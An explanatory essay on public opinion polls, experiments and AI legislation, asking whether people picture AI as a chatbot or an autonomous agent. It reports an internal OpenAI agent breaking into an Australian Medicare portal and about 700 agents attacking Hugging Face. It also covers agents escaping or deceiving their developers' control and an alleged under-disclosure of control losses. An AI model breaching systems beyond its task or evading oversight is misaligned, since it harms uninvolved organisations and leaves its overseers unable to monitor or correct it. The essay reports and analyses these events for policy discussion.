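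With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so each extra switch doubles the work of trying them all. Researchers knew of faster methods, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed by any method must still grow exponentially, as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. Many results about how hard other problems are relied on this hypothesis. The algorithm refutes it because the exponent, written as "o(n)" in the title, eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, with no human input.

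Someone using the public version of Claude that day could not have known this. People learned of it because Anthropic chose to publish it. Companies usually want to publish a result on a famous theorem, but they have less reason to publish an account of an agent that wasted a week or got around a restriction. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies will use their most advanced systems internally first. It warns that a company could lose control of such a system, or use it to gain great power, before outsiders noticed.

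AI companies sometimes let outsiders examine their internal work. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave researchers a high level of access so that they could judge how much AI was speeding up its work. They concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its broad conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the removed information was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster.

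That is a fair reason to keep something secret, and speeding up competitors could make AI more dangerous. But the redactions prevent readers from checking the conclusion, and METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The writer and investor Ramez Naam called the redactions irresponsible in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) and praised OpenAI for publishing more detailed data. But OpenAI itself set the goal of an automated research intern, defined the term and took the measurements that showed it had succeeded.

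### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a Medicare portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. It had already tried and failed to reach non-public data at another Australian institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament.

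| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for cybersecurity tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security weakness |
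| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

The Australian government heard nothing about the incident for 83 days, and its most senior people did not find out for another nine. Some of the delay was ordinary human slowness, because OpenAI waited about four weeks to send an email, which then sat unread for a day and a half. But OpenAI took nearly two months just to record the incident, and did so only after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", too many for anyone to read as they happened.

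The agent's failure, unlike a chatbot's wrong answer about medical spending, affected an organisation that had never used the agent and didn't know it was there. Even someone who read the agent's final report might have seen only useful figures, with no sign that anything was wrong with how it got them.

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records or personal information, or that it deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted that the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026). He also criticised the company's response (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

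The case is also weak evidence of how often the agents people can buy do such things, because this one was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. One breach among billions of runs would be extremely rare, though the review could have missed others. Even a very rare failure can affect someone when there are that many runs.

### What the chatbot picture still gets right

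Most people who use AI still use it through conversation. In the British government's survey, AI that answers in text or speech had about three times as many recent users as AI that acts by itself at work. Someone who expects ChatGPT to wait for a question will usually be right about their own use of it, though the same expectation may not hold for other systems running in data centres.

The tool picture is also right in one important way, because people set the goals and own the systems. OpenAI says people still choose its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. Pagano guided the agents at DeepMind. Even the Medicare agent was working on an assignment from OpenAI, which owned the computers it ran on. But OpenAI didn't know for weeks what the agent had done. Knowing who owns an agent helps more in deciding who is responsible for it than in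 telling whether anyone is monitoring it.

People also have good reason to keep checking AI's work. A model that succeeds half the time may be useful to a researcher who can test the result, but an office sending invoices needs a much more reliable one. Naam therefore looked at the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. According to Faisal, he used the companies' internal data to estimate that length at about 9 minutes of human work at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If Naam is right, anyone who wants dependable results should still give AI small pieces of work and check each one, much as people do with a chatbot.

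Those ratios are less certain than they look, because Naam compared the companies' data with estimates others had extrapolated from general test scores. Some tasks that employees gave to AI may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. But OpenAI found that its models did worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's easier, more checkable ones, so the gap itself is probably real.

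AI is weakest at tasks where it is hard to say what a good answer looks like. A test can show whether code works, but it may take months to find out whether a promising research idea does. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers to use, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits the view that AI is a "normal technology" and that people will stay involved in work that is hard to specify.

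The models are getting better at this kind of work too. A year earlier, METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has since reached "borderline above the bar". METR doesn't yet have enough tasks of this kind to tell how fast models are improving at them.

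## Whether people's picture of AI changes their support for regulation

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, which suggests that picturing it as a chatbot hasn't made them complacent. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey of 1,330 adults that began in February 2026, the same month Pew found that fewer than one American in 200 thought first of agents. Sixty-five percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent said it had done too much.

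The chatbot picture might still lead people to support the wrong rules, or to support good ones without caring enough to vote for them. Asking people whether the government should do more can't reveal either problem.

### Wanting regulation without thinking of agents

Support for regulation is broad and fairly steady. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated its question in June and July 2026, mostly with the same people, 68 percent said the government had done too little, which was not a statistically significant change from its earlier survey (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That view was held by 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked a similar question in March, and 74 percent said the government wasn't doing enough, up from 69 percent a year earlier. Even among the few people who told Annenberg in the spring that AI's impact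 would be very positive, 43 percent thought the government had done too little.

Over the two surveys, Annenberg asked how AI would affect 13 areas of life. Respondents most often expected a negative impact on personal privacy (69 percent), children's safety online (61 percent) and jobs (58 percent). Someone who thinks of AI as a chatbot could have all three worries. A parent may dislike what a chatbot tells a child, and a copywriter may expect to lose work to one. None of the 13 areas was about AI acting unsupervised, so we can't tell from these surveys how much worry about that adds to the demand for regulation.

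Other polls suggest that many people do worry about it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though they would rather slow AI's development than stop it. In the same month, a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same about promoting innovation.

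*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, about that poll. He worries about losing his job and imagines self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night, loading and unloading. He didn't need to be taught about software agents to picture AI as something very different from a chatbot.

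If using chatbots made people complacent, the heaviest users of AI should want regulation least. Annenberg's figures are slightly in line with this, since 63 percent of heavy users said the government had done too little, compared with 71 percent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. But the gap is small enough to be chance. Even if it is real, the reason could just as well be that heavy users were much more likely to expect AI to be good for the country.

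### Who would not want an off switch?

Support for particular measures can be even higher. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82 percent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The institute describes its work as independent research, although the report's title sounds like advocacy. It recruited respondents from online panels that anyone can choose to join, and some people agree with almost any statement in a poll.

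The off-switch question also left people to imagine the switch, because the institute didn't say what it would be. Its report mentions several possibilities, from controls on the chips that AI runs on to cutting a data centre's power. Someone who pictures a chatbot might think of closing a window, assume that the switch already exists, and agree because nothing would have to change. The poll counts that answer the same as a yes from someone who pictures a company's agents spread over thousands of servers, which would be much harder to switch off.

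An off switch also helps only if someone knows to use it. OpenAI took nearly two months to record that one of its agents had got into the Australian Medicare portal, and by then the agent was no longer running.

The institute's other questions gave people a choice or asked about one specific proposal. Oversight won every time, but by different amounts.

| What the question asked | For oversight | For the alternative, or against |
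|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation? | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release? | 71% | 13% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe? | 66% | 21% |
| Required government review, or voluntary review? | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by the government, or by companies? | 62% | 24% |
| Federal national-security testing? | 59% | 23% |

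The 78 percent is partly due to the options people were given. One was standards that would stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and stop AI from evading human control. The other was no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a smaller majority from August 2026, when the option of less regulation included a reason to choose it. Fifty-nine percent wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, and 25 percent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

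Changing the alternative can affect support even more. In AI Policy Institute polling, 57 percent chose to ban local data centres when the alternative was allowing them with no AI rules, but only 38 percent did when the alternative was allowing them with safety rules. People evidently don't have a settled set of preferences about AI policy, so a poll that describes a danger and a remedy can't show that they would have thought of either on their own.

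The chatbot picture could still matter for one popular measure, testing before release. Such testing does not address risks from a system while it is still in internal use, as the Medicare agent was, but people who know AI as a product they open may assume it covers every risk. The institute compares Democrats' and Republicans' support for 15 measures. None is specifically about internal use, though about seven in ten people in both parties favoured protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. No poll here shows whether people would want rules for internal use if they knew about it.

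How much people care is harder to measure. In May 2026, 40 percent of registered voters told Fox News that it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 percent said it was very urgent. But it's easier to call an issue urgent than to change your vote because of it. It's also unclear which party a voter who cares about AI regulation should support. In the poll that Labow describes, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. A better test would be to ask people which issues decided their vote, without mentioning AI first.

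### Fear, knowledge and support

People who think AI is dangerous are much more likely to want it regulated. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. They measured perceived risk with four statements, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm future generations. They reported differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely answers vary. Among people with similar backgrounds and similar trust in AI and institutions, those who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored about half a standard deviation higher on support for slowing AI down, and 0.59 higher on support for banning some advanced kinds of AI.

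Trust mattered less, though people who trusted AI more were less supportive of both slowdowns and bans. People who trusted the government more were more supportive, but only after Bullock and colleagues controlled for the other kinds of trust. Before that adjustment, trust in government had almost no connection with support for slowing AI down, because people who trusted the government also tended to trust AI and the companies that make it, and the opposing associations roughly cancelled out.

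Perceived risk is strongly linked to support for regulation partly because the questions about them are so similar. Someone who agrees that AI may harm future generations and that the government should slow it down may be expressing the same opinion twice. Perceived risk is also different from a mental model of AI. One person may fear fake videos and another agents that escape supervision, and both could score six out of seven on perceived risk. Two people can also picture the same chatbot and disagree about AI, as in the Second Raven study.

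Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found the same link with risk in a survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they asked how far people agreed that "AI requires regulation". Support was above the midpoint in every country. It was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest in India and South Africa. People who knew more about AI supported regulation more.

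Lundgren and Tallberg also showed people pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals differed at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either other feature. The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI's consequences were unpredictable.

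The question about predictability asked about AI's consequences for society, so it is not a good measure of how people picture AI itself. A person may find ChatGPT predictable and still have no idea how it will affect the job market. The knowledge test is not a good measure either. People counted as knowledgeable if they correctly answered three factual questions, whose answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes. Someone could easily pass and still think that AI does nothing until asked.

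The two researchers found no link between support for regulation and left-right ideology, but this may not hold everywhere. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. They found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's political leaning and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate.

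In the most relevant survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults whether AI can already do each of 16 things. The firm ran the survey in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called for a pause in advanced AI development in 2023. The 24 percent of people who scored high for correct answers were more likely than others to want strong regulation. Seventy-seven percent of these high scorers thought the chance of AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, against 52 percent of low scorers.

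This finding may not show that knowing what AI can do makes people more cautious, because the score partly measures fear of AI. People earned points for knowing that AI can deceive humans and can act to avoid being shut down, and fewer than half got the deception question right. Someone who fears AI but knows little about it would probably guess both correctly. High scorers also tended to be older and better educated, which could explain some of the gap.

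People with more experience of AI tended to have the opposite attitude. Thirty-nine percent of daily AI users supported unrestricted development, the same share as among people with low scores. Among people who worked on AI, 52 percent did. Daily users mostly see AI do what they ask, which may reassure them, and people who work on AI also earn a living from it. Being familiar with AI and knowing about its more worrying abilities may therefore push people in different directions.

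In a Bryson Gillette poll, everyone read that AI at the level of human experts meant "autonomous AI systems that can independently pursue complex goals" before answering questions about it. Fifty-six percent then said that it should never be developed, or should be developed only after it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. No comparison group answered without reading the description, so the poll can't show how much the description affected the answers.

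### Corion and the cool breeze

In an experiment, Pauketat and colleagues told people about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and searches for information. In one version, Corion couldn't turn itself on and stayed off until somebody wanted a new calculation, much as a chatbot waits for a question. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, decided to stop doing calculations and spent a long time reading about wind and heat. In other versions, the researchers told people whether Corion could feel the breeze and enjoy it.

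People in the first experiment noticed the difference, rating Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 in the autonomous version and 12 in the other. They then said how harmful they thought AI was and whether they supported bans on certain kinds of advanced AI.

| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | More perceived harm, no clear change in support for bans | Not tested |
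| 2 | 256 | Not tested | More perceived harm, more support for bans |
| 3 | 741 | More perceived harm, no clear change in support for bans | No clear change in perceived harm, less support for bans |
| 4 | 1,451 | More perceived harm, no clear change in support for bans | No clear change in either |

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that tested it, but never clearly changed support for bans. The results for sentience are too inconsistent to rely on. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's release may have changed people's reactions between the second and third experiments, or that labelling autonomy and sentience separately confused people who think of them as one thing.

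The null result for autonomy is not very surprising, because describing an AI as autonomous had only a small effect on perceived harm, about 0.11 standard deviations in the largest experiment. People who saw more harm in AI also tended to support bans, with a correlation of 0.58. If all of that correlation came from perceived harm leading people to want bans, the description should have raised support for bans by about 0.11 × 0.58, or 0.06 standard deviations, which is too small to detect reliably even with 1,451 people. An effect three times as large would probably have shown up, so the experiment is evidence that describing an AI as autonomous does not greatly change what people want banned.

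The results are weaker evidence about support for other rules, because Pauketat and colleagues asked about bans, including bans on sentient AI and on "AI-enhanced humans". Someone alarmed by an assistant that switches itself on might want rules that don't ban anything, such as a requirement to keep a record of what it does or to have a person approve its plans. The questions didn't cover these rules.

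The story may also have made some people sympathetic. All participants read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues went home. Autonomy increased people's moral concern for AI as well as their sense of threat, and a person who felt both might be no more supportive of a ban than before. Corion also isn't much like a real agent. An agent that repairs code overnight is working on something a person asked for and doesn't abandon the job to read about the weather.

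### AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060

In a March 2024 experiment with 2,440 American adults, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tried to change when people expected powerful AI to arrive, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts predicted AI and robots could replace workers ranging from software engineers to nurses, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. A fourth group got no date.

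People then said when they expected machines to take over their own jobs and other people's, and how worried they were. They also said whether they supported policies such as retraining workers, a universal basic income and limits on automation. Their views on policy hardly changed. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest this may be because it seemed more believable than the forecasts with earlier dates.

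This result counts against the idea that telling people AI is coming soon will make them demand action, as Shumer seems to hope. But it's a weak test of whether picturing AI as a chatbot changes support for regulation. The experiment varied the date and let people imagine the AI however they liked, so someone could have pictured a very good chatbot whether the date was 2026 or 2060. Most of the policies were also about helping workers, and a person could think AI will take many jobs without thinking it needs closer supervision.

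In March 2024 people also had little reason to believe that AI could replace teachers and nurses within two years, so they could easily ignore a stranger's forecast that it would. Someone who has watched an AI agent do a week of their own work might respond very differently, but Menon and Zhang couldn't have tested that at the time.

### Why some messages change opinions

Other experiments have changed what people think. Hou and colleagues' excerpts about AI's dangers made readers more pessimistic about its effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Heinrich and Witko in which describing AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulating it among people who knew more about technology. Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier research in which describing a robot as autonomous increased support for halting robotics research, which contradicts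 the simplest reading of their own results.

One likely reason for the difference is that a warning describes what could go wrong, while the story described only how Corion switched itself on and changed its mind about what to do. People had to decide for themselves whether that was dangerous and then whether a ban would help, and many probably never got to the question of a ban.

The policy question may also need to fit the threat. Halting robotics research is an obvious response to an alarming robot, while banning AI-enhanced humans is a much less obvious response to an assistant interested in wind. Pauketat and colleagues also suggest that learning about one AI may do little to change what people want done about AI in general.

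High initial support, which could make further increases difficult, can't explain the results for Corion very well. When Bullock and colleagues asked similar survey questions about bans in 2023, the average answer was about 4.7 out of 7, which left plenty of room for support to increase.

Opinion about something specific can change quickly. Between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, the share of Americans opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI barely changed. People can go to a local meeting to try to stop a data centre, but they get no notice when a company starts running a thousand agents on existing servers.

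If knowledge of agents works the same way, it might change which rules people ask for without changing how many say they want regulation. Neither Pauketat and colleagues nor Menon and Zhang could have detected this, because neither team showed people an agent at work or asked about rules designed for agents. A better experiment would show one group a recording of an agent working through the night and another group a chatbot answering questions about the same job. Both groups would then choose whether inspectors should spend a limited budget on testing products before release, checking records of what agents have done, or examining the systems companies use internally.

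## Whether laws are written around chatbots

In the first half of 2026, companion chatbots were the most active area of AI lawmaking in the American states, while agents rarely had a category of their own. That fits the idea that lawmakers regulate the AI they and their voters see. But most of the AI laws states passed covered other subjects, and California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most capable models that apply whether or not anyone uses them as chatbots.

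### About one AI law in eight

Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 AI laws that states had enacted that year by 1 July. Of these, 14, or about 13 percent, were on companion chatbots. Legislators had introduced more than 100 bills on that subject.

State lawmakers' interest in chatbots grew quickly. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025) covered 210 state AI bills affecting industry, of which 3.8 percent, or about eight, concerned chatbots. Early in the 2026 sessions, the same organisation's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills across 34 states.

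Other counts differ widely. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* says chatbot laws far outpaced any other category, but in March the Free State Foundation (2026) found only 22 chatbot bills, against 188 on deepfakes. The organisations probably defined the category differently, since a bill on children's online safety could be counted as a chatbot bill or left out. Chatbots clearly became a major subject of legislation in 2026, but whether they were the biggest depends on which count is used.

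The 18 categories that the Future of Privacy Forum used for 2025 don't include agents. The main report, *The State of State AI 2025*, treats them as an emerging question. But a law can apply to agents without mentioning them. If a state restricts how insurers use AI to decide claims, the restriction applies whether the insurer uses a chatbot, an agent or a much simpler program.

By Brennen's count, states passed at least six laws on health insurers' use of AI in the first half of 2026, and several more on software that changes prices based on demand or the customer. Patients and shoppers hardly ever see this kind of AI, but lawmakers evidently notice problems even with AI that isn't a chatbot.

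### A companion law and an agent with no companion

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, its main requirements are that operators disclose that the chatbot isn't human, have a procedure for users in a mental health crisis, and protect minors, for example by blocking sexual content and prompting them to take breaks. The statute defines a companion chatbot as a system that people talk to in ordinary language, that gives human-like replies, and that can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over many conversations.

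An agent that updates a company's customer records whenever an email comes in has no user who might mistake it for a person or confide in it, and no child who needs a break from it. SB 243 probably wouldn't apply even if the agent wrote back to the customers, because the statute exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or business operations. Nothing in the law would help if the agent wiped half the records overnight.

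MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes the target of these laws as systems designed to build ongoing emotional relationships, particularly with minors. A law written for those systems doesn't show that lawmakers misunderstood AI or overlooked its other forms.

The limits of SB 243 matter more when a companion app can also use a person's email and bank card. The law covers what the app must do if that person writes about suicide, but it has no rules about what the app may buy. A company could comply with it even if its app spent a customer's savings, though payment and consumer protection laws might still apply.

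Most of the state laws passed in 2026 build on California's law and a similar New York law from 2025, according to Brennen. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes a federal bill that would also require breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use. A California proposal still under consideration in July 2026 would go further and require companies to assess a companion chatbot's risks before releasing it.

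### Intended purpose in the EU

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, so its basic design can't be a reaction to ChatGPT. It resembles product safety law, and it fits the tool picture better than the chatbot picture. Much depends on a system's "intended purpose", which is the use that its provider specifies in places such as the instructions and the advertising. The Act sorts uses roughly as follows:

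- It bans a few, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment.
- It treats others as high-risk, including ranking job applicants and judging whether someone can have a loan. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.
- It requires disclosure for some, so that people know when they are talking to an AI.
- It leaves most of the rest with few special duties.

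This works well for a program that ranks job applicants, because its maker knows what it is for and can test it on that task. A general-purpose agent is harder to classify. An office might use the same agent to tidy a spreadsheet on Monday and rank 200 job applicants on Tuesday, and only the second task is on the high-risk list.

The Act addresses this by giving a provider's duties to a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system and so makes it high-risk. The office would then be responsible for managing the risks of a model that it didn't train and can't inspect. But it may not have changed the purpose deliberately. If a manager asks the agent to "fill this vacancy", the agent might rank the applicants as one step among many, even though nobody decided to use AI for that.

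EU lawmakers later added separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Providers must document a model and give information to companies that build on it. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties don't depend on the interface, so a developer can't avoid them by selling the model as an agent.

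The rules do have gaps for agents. The duties mainly concern the model, but the damage an agent can do also depends on its tools and permissions, which another company may have chosen. The Act also largely exempts models used only for research before they are put on the market. An unreleased model that runs agents inside a laboratory could therefore fall outside the rules even if it affects people elsewhere.

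Most of the Act's provisions were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in the spring EU negotiators reached a political agreement to amend and simplify some of them, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). The Commission had wanted to delay the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment until as late as December 2027.

### Laws on the most capable models

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the best evidence that lawmakers can think beyond chatbots. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law defines its scope by the model and its developer. It applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and it places extra duties on the largest companies. A model used only to run agents in a data centre would be covered on the same terms as one that writes for the public.

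The statute also describes AI acting alone. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's or user's control. Large developers must confidentially send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. These provisions would be unnecessary if AI only answered questions that people typed.

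New York's RAISE Act and a newer Illinois law take a similar approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| Law | What it covers | Where it stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | The most capable models | In force since January 2026 |
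| New York RAISE Act | The most capable models | Signed and amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois frontier law | The most capable models | Enacted, with outside audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | AI systems by use, and general-purpose models | Partly in force, with amendments agreed in 2026 |

AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026) gives the RAISE Act's start date and lists an amendment that brought the act closer to California's law.

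The number of laws is a poor guide to how much of the industry they affect. Fourteen chatbot laws passed in six months, compared with three laws on powerful models in two years, but only a few companies train powerful models, and one law in California can reach several of them. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and, according to Engine, described the process as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows.

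Unlike SB 243, all three laws can apply to any interface, but they cover only a few developers and mostly the worst dangers. They are unlikely to cover a small company's agent that runs on somebody else's model and loses a customer's records.

### An attack that California's law didn't cover

In July 2026, about 700 agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for roughly two and a half days. SB 53 is California's first law on the most capable models, but the state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

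Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger (Mayer Brown, 2025). Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that term covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. A model deceiving the developer to get around its controls counts only if it shows that the danger of a catastrophe has materially increased. Hugging Face said the attackers reached five customer datasets.

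California's lawmakers foresaw agents escaping control, but their law still didn't require a report when hundreds of them did. Politics explains this better than a mistaken picture of AI does, because the lawmakers described the right kind of event but set a very high threshold for reporting it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom had also vetoed SB 1047, an earlier, broader bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, who told Pho that this was a mistake. In August 2026, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

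In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 more generously, as a law meant to produce evidence for later rules by letting companies design their own precautions and giving the state ways to check them. That is a sensible way to regulate something that changes quickly, but it works only if the state hears about incidents like this one. Ziosi lists better incident reporting among the things California still needs.

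In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Both are general laws that can apply to a factory or a shop. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation and court orders to stop the practices it calls unlawful. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

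The complaint rejects talk of "rogue" AI. In a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. This resembles the argument that calling AI a tool keeps people answerable for it, though the complaint also calls the agents autonomous. If the court agrees, companies could be liable for what their agents do even where no law mentions agents.

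Four advocacy groups brought a separate case against five AI developers under the same competition law. In a footnote to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), their lawyers tell the court that an agent "does more than just answer questions", apparently because they thought a judge in late 2026 might still not know this.

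### What local officials knew in 2022 and 2023

There is some direct evidence of how well officials think they understand AI, but it is old. In *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Across the two surveys, 52 percent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30 percent felt adequately informed.

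Officials' support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent between the surveys. It rose much more among Republicans (from 43 to 68 percent) than among Democrats (from 75 to 84 percent). ChatGPT came out in between and may well have made officials keener to regulate AI, though Hatz and colleagues couldn't rule out other causes.

The local officials' expectations of AI didn't sound like a description of a chatbot. Eighty-three percent expected it to increase surveillance over the coming decades, and 69 percent expected it to increase misinformation. The policies with the most support were stricter data privacy rules and retraining for workers. Officials who worried about surveillance and jobs may still not have known what an AI agent was, since few people did in 2023. Local officials also don't write state or federal law, so the survey can't show what the legislators behind SB 53 or SB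 243 knew.

### Laws that follow a death

Reports of children coming to harm explain the spread of chatbot laws more simply than a mistaken picture of AI among legislators does. Even a legislator who fully understood agents could have voted for all of the bills in response to those reports. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026) traces the wave of bills to his death and similar cases, and the Future of Privacy Forum also links the bills to young people's safety and several high-profile incidents.

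The subject was also politically safe. By Brennen's count, eight of the states that passed companion chatbot laws in 2026 were under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but named child safety as an area federal officials should leave alone. Brennen thinks the states would probably have taken up the subject anyway, though the order may have made it less risky than others.

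If lawmakers respond to harm, they should also respond to harm from agents, and some members of Congress quickly did. Soon after the attack on Hugging Face, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. They cited the attack as a reason.

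Past harm can't be the whole explanation, since California passed SB 53 before the attack to address catastrophes that hadn't happened. How visible a harm is may also affect whether it becomes a political issue. Parents can read what a chatbot wrote to their child, while the Australian government took months to learn of the Medicare breach.

It is too early to say whether the states will treat agents differently from chatbots. Most legislatures had finished their 2026 sessions before the attack on Hugging Face, so most state legislators will get their first real chance to respond in 2027. Laws can also lag behind events, as SB 243 did when it took effect almost two years after Setzer's death.
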